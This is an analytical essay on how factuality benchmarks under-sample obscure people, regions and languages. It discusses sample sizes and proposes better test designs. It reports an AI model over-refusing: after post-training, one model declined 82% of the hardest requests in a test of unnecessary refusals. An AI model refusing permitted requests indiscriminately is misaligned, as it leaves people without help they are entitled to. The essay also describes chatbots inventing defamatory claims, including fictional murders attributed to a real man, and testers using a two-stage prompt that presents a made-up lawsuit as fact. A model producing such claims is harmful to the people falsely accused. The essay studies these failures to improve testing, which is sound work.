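The test has half as many questions about the region as would be proportional to the region's population, but twice as many as would be proportional to how often users ask about it. A test meant to find serious harm would need five times as many questions about the region as this one has.

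Each target has a drawback. A test that matches the world's population would mostly cover people nobody asks a chatbot about. A test that matches users' questions depends on who already uses the product. If a chatbot answers badly in Hausa, Hausa speakers will presumably use it less, so a test drawn from its records will contain little Hausa. A test that matches harm would be the most useful for protecting people, but nobody knows the distribution of serious false accusations, so researchers would have to start with a guess and revise it.

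### What the main tests contain

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions written by people OpenAI calls AI trainers. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the trainers had to find supporting pages on at least two different websites, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. The paper sorts the questions by topic and type of answer, but not by the country, gender or fame of their subjects.

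SimpleQA's subjects partly reflect what the trainers found easy to write about. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of SimpleQA's questions, or nearly 3%, ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. These questions provide almost no evidence about how accurately models describe Colombians, although a count by country would suggest that SimpleQA oversamples Colombia more than fourfold, since the country has about 0.6% of the world's people.

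Haas and colleagues at Google cut the test to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source page, then balanced the rest by answer type and topic, but not by country or gender. They also dropped 809 questions because their source pages belonged to publishers that restrict how AI companies use their sites. If such publishers are more common in some countries than in others, this step changed which countries the test covers.

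All the questions in OpenAI's PersonQA test are about people. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts, but it has not released the questions, so outsiders can't check which people they cover. It is uncertain whether OpenAI has published a breakdown by country, gender or fame.

Jackson and colleagues chose the professional fields in AA-Omniscience partly by economic importance, and those fields account for 44% of wages in the United States. This selection is reasonable for a company choosing a model for office work, but it gives no weight to most of the world's population. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. They publish results by field, but not by the country, gender or fame of the subjects.

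In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing the effect of obscurity. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, chosen to vary in nationality, profession and rarity, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and these percentages exclude them. The models are from 2023, but few later biography tests report results by rarity.

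### Translation adds languages but not subjects

Most of the better-known tests use only one or two languages. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test, which covers English and Chinese, with eight earlier ones, six in English and two in Chinese. Tests in Arabic, Hindi and other languages exist, but model developers report results from them less often.

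Test makers usually add languages by translating an English test. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is a translated version of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. It covers 42 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Shona and Yoruba. Professional translators worked on 14 of them and volunteers on 11, and 16 have only machine translations.

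The team also had people label 2,850 of the English questions. About 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions about a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the questions that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 1.1% African cultures and 0.7% Indigenous ones. Fewer than ten of the labeled questions concerned African cultures, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

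The Yoruba version of this test contains questions about American law and history. Translating the questions helps isolate the effect of language, but it adds nothing about Yoruba-speaking people. The multiple-choice format also limits what the test can show about confabulation, because picking from a list doesn't show whether a model would have invented an answer.

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for questions that depend on cultural knowledge and questions that don't. When they ranked 14 models using only the culturally dependent questions, an average of 5.7 ranks changed compared with the full labeled sample, while using only the other questions changed 3.4. Some of the extra movement is probably noise, because there are far fewer culturally dependent questions. A high rank on those questions mostly reflects knowledge of the United States.

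### How tests built from Wikipedia leave people out

Tests built from Wikipedia miss nearly everyone. English Wikipedia has roughly a million biographies of living people, about one for every 8,000 people alive. Articles are uncommon even among people with some public record. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi found no English article for 66% of the people and things in their NameRank test, or for 92% of the working researchers. They counted an article only if it clearly matched the right person, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

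Chatbot users also ask about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 people, places and other subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. Half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, and the models consistently hallucinated more about those. The researchers checked the answers against web pages, so even this test leaves out people with no useful search results.

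A test based on users' questions can still leave out these subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions that reflect what many users want to know, but only includes those whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Its developers, like WikiProfile's, chose Wikipedia to test facts that models had probably encountered in training, so the scores are equally weak evidence about people without an article.

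NameRank covers people who are less well known, but not private people in general. Li and Shi chose groups with published lists or records, so everyone in the test had done something that someone recorded. The results may not hold for private people such as shopkeepers.

### How choosing hard questions hides a gap

Test developers often keep questions that existing models get wrong, so that future models have room to improve. SimpleQA's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Haas and colleagues also favored the hardest questions within each topic and answer type. The AA-Omniscience and FACTS questions went through similar filters.

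Keeping only the questions that a model fails makes a test less useful for comparing groups. Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions about each of two groups, and a model fails 20% of those about group A and 60% of those about group B. If they keep only the failures, the test contains 200 questions about A and 600 about B, and the model fails all of them. The original gap now appears only in the number of questions about each group. If the researchers then keep 200 questions per group for balance, the test no longer shows the gap at all.

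Real filters are less extreme, and other models will still get some of the questions right. But any such filter tends to shrink the difference between groups. To compare groups fairly, researchers need to choose the questions before seeing how models answer them, or publish the error rates from before the filtering.

### What a small share of the questions conceals

An overall error rate can look good even when a model does very badly on questions about a small group. Suppose 30 of a test's 1,000 questions are about one group, and the model gives false answers to half of those and to 10% of the rest. Its overall false-answer rate is then 11.2%.

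- The group produces 0.50 × 30 = 15 false answers.
- The remaining questions produce 0.10 × 970 = 97.
- The overall rate is 112 / 1,000 = 11.2%.

If the model did as well on the group as on everyone else, the overall rate would be 10%. The fivefold difference adds only 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error for the whole test (about 2 points). A developer trying to lower the overall rate also has little reason to fix the problem. Halving the group's error rate to 25% would lower the overall rate by 0.75 points, while cutting the rate for everyone else from 10% to 9% would lower it by 0.97.

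In this example, reporting the group's results separately would be enough to reveal the problem. With 30 questions and a 50% error rate, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the group's error rate is clearly above 10%.

Smaller gaps require many more questions. If the measured rate for the group is about 15%, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 30) ≈ 0.13

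or 13 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%. (A formula better suited to small samples gives 6% to 32%, which is hardly more informative.) A researcher can't tell from this whether the model does better on the group than on everyone else, or twice as badly.

To tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one, researchers need about 680 questions per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

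With 680 questions about each of two groups, a test will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. If there is no gap, it will still report one about one time in twenty. If only 3% of the questions were about one of the groups, the test would need nearly 23,000 questions to include 680 about that group. Deliberately asking 680 about each group requires only 1,360.

These calculations assume that each question is independent, which is untrue if many of them concern the same person. A model that confuses someone with a namesake may get her job, employer and birthplace wrong together. The effective number of questions is roughly

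*n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number of questions about each, and *r* is the correlation between errors about the same person. With 30 people, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 answers are worth only about 81 independent ones. FActScore checked thousands of claims, but they concerned only 183 people. Dividing those people into five equal groups would leave about 37 in each.

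### A test designed around rare subjects

TailNLG, from Draetta and colleagues, deliberately includes obscure subjects. About two thirds of its items are about subjects with sparse Wikidata entries. Each item gives a model a few facts, such as a person's occupation and citizenship, to express in English, Italian or Spanish. Because the model doesn't need to remember anything about the subject, the test measures whether it can restate facts about an obscure person without distorting them, which matters when models answer from retrieved text.

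The results depend on how the researchers measured quality. Where differences were statistically significant, the larger model in each of three families wrote sentences closer to the reference sentences in meaning for well-known subjects, but closer in wording for obscure ones. The Llama and Qwen models were less certain when writing about obscure subjects, while the Gemma model was more certain. These mixed results are weak evidence that obscurity alone makes restating facts harder.

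Automatic scores can also miss errors that matter to the person described. One Italian sentence about the Swiss fashion model Amanda Ammann correctly gave her nationality in the feminine but gave her occupation in the masculine. Because most of the words were right, the mistake would only slightly lower a score based on word overlap.

Draetta and colleagues acknowledge that counting database entries ignores the cultural reasons why some subjects have few. A test made up entirely of obscure people could still include too few women or Africans. The researchers' definition of rarity also depends partly on which of three European languages have an article about the subject, so someone well known in Turkey or Japan could count as obscure.

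### A test on private people

The developers of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open Swiss models, tested whether the models would defame private people. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who seeks information about a real person and receives an answer that is partly wrong and damaging. Before release, testers examined the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, with Serbian as the low-resource language.

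In one part of the test, testers used a two-stage prompt that presented the person's involvement in a made-up lawsuit as fact, and checked whether the model accepted this. In the other, they looked for descriptions accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about the person's life. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was of this kind, combining his real home town with invented murders.

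The models declined to answer in the vast majority of cases. When they answered, they added warnings or wrote something too vague to connect with a real person. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results varied considerably by language and by name.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on private people, but Xu and colleagues report it only in words. They don't state how many names or prompts they used, how they chose the people, or how often the models accepted the lawsuit in Serbian. "The vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%, a big difference for the people in the remainder. They also call the models an improvement on other common open models without giving figures.

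One language can't establish a general pattern, either. Serbian has far more digital text than most languages of Africa or the Americas, so the models could do worse in those. But Serbian was also the only language in which the models didn't consistently warn users about harmful health advice in another part of the evaluation, so the lawsuit result is less likely to be due to chance in the few names used.

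The many refusals may also reflect a general tendency to decline requests. On the hardest part of a test of unnecessary refusals, the smaller model declined 82% of requests, up from 4% after the first stage of post-training. Some of those requests should be refused, so Xu and colleagues treat only the increase as meaningful. Refusals protect a private person in either case, but a model that declines requests indiscriminately has not learned to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

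### Why better tests are difficult

Researchers can grade an answer about a person only if they know the truth about that person. SimpleQA requires two supporting websites, which would exclude most obscure people, such as a shopkeeper, and FActScore requires a Wikipedia page. Counting every unsupported claim as false will exaggerate the errors about obscure people, because true claims about them will more often lack written support. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims by the search-based chatbot Perplexity that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that three of the labels were wrong, typically because the subject's Wikipedia page didn't mention the fact.

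Serious accusations are easier to grade than full biographies. If a model generates a claim that a randomly chosen ordinary person murdered two children, the claim is almost certainly false, and researchers can check it without knowing the rest of the person's biography. A test limited to such accusations would miss errors such as wrong birthdays, but it would cover the most damaging ones.

Privacy is another obstacle, because researchers would have to compile information about people who never sought attention, send their names to AI companies and store any accusations the models made. Publishing the questions and answers would put that material online, where later models might train on it. Jackson and colleagues keep 90% of AA-Omniscience private to prevent models from training on the answers. A test of private people could withhold every name and publish only the counts of false claims.

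Human checking is expensive, though perhaps less so than developers might suggest. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography to have people compare English text with a Wikipedia page. At that price, checking 680 biographies for each of ten groups would cost about $27,000 per model. Checking claims about a private person in Wolof would cost more, and automatic graders may be less reliable in languages with little text.

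A test's contents also depend on which native speakers are available. Nine volunteers wrote TailNLG's first reference sentences: 344 in Italian, 142 in Spanish and 130 in English. Italian had the most because more Italian speakers were available. The researchers used translation software to produce the missing sentences, then had native speakers check a sample of the weakest translations. This works for three well-documented European languages, but translation software is much less dependable for many others.

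Rules for choosing which languages to test can exclude languages with very little text, which most need testing. Azime and colleagues rank African languages by how ready they are for AI safety tests, based on available text, existing test scores, numbers of speakers and national AI policies. They put every language missing from a 200-language translation dataset in the lowest category, except Nigerian Pidgin. That leaves 58 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa for the higher categories. The ranking is a practical way to decide where to begin testing, but developers who test only "ready" languages will learn least about the ones in which models are likely to do worst.

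### Designs that would reach more people

Tests that use invented people, such as those in NameRank, avoid the privacy problem and don't need reference answers, since any specific claim about an invented person is false. PHANTOMBENCH's method of recombining real names could produce many more such people.

Tests with invented people could also help separate the effect of minority status from that of rarity. Researchers could describe the same fictional teacher as Kenyan, Korean or Norwegian, with a suitable name, and count how often each model invents a biography. No text exists about any of these teachers, so differences in the results can't come from how much a model has learned about each one. They could still come from how familiar the parts of each name are, so each group would need both common and rare names. These tests also can't measure what happens when a model has learned a little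 about someone, which is when a cautious model may be most likely to err.

Volunteers can fill that gap, because they know which claims about themselves are true. Martin Monperrus did a version of this with one participant when he tested what models said about him. The main weakness is that people who volunteer for a study of AI are probably better educated and more visible online than average, so recruiting from a random sample of addresses would be better than advertising. Researchers would also need a plan for answers that contain accusations against a volunteer's relatives, who never agreed to take part.

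Sampling by level of fame lets researchers compare groups that are equally well known. Li and Shi did this for 258 news events. They sorted candidate events by Wikipedia page views and region, then took no more than 14 from each combination. After adjusting for page views, models recognized events in the Middle East and Africa about as often as events in the English-speaking countries of North America and Oceania. Recognition of events in South and Southeast Asia was 7 percentage points lower. Of six regional differences, only this one was statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The same design would work for people, with added levels for those who appear only in local news, only in official records or nowhere online.

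Reporting results by group is the easiest improvement, because developers can do it with tests they already run. They would need to label the subjects by country, gender and level of fame, then publish the number of correct, false and declined answers for each group. Results for groups with too few questions should include a margin of error, so that readers don't mistake a lucky result on 30 questions for equal treatment.

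Separate results would also let readers choose how to weight them. Suppose a model gives false answers to 50% of questions about the region in the opening example and 10% of questions about everywhere else. Its overall error rate is 16.4% if the two areas are weighted by their share of the world's population, 11.6% if weighted by their share of users' questions, and 26% if weighted by their share of serious false accusations.
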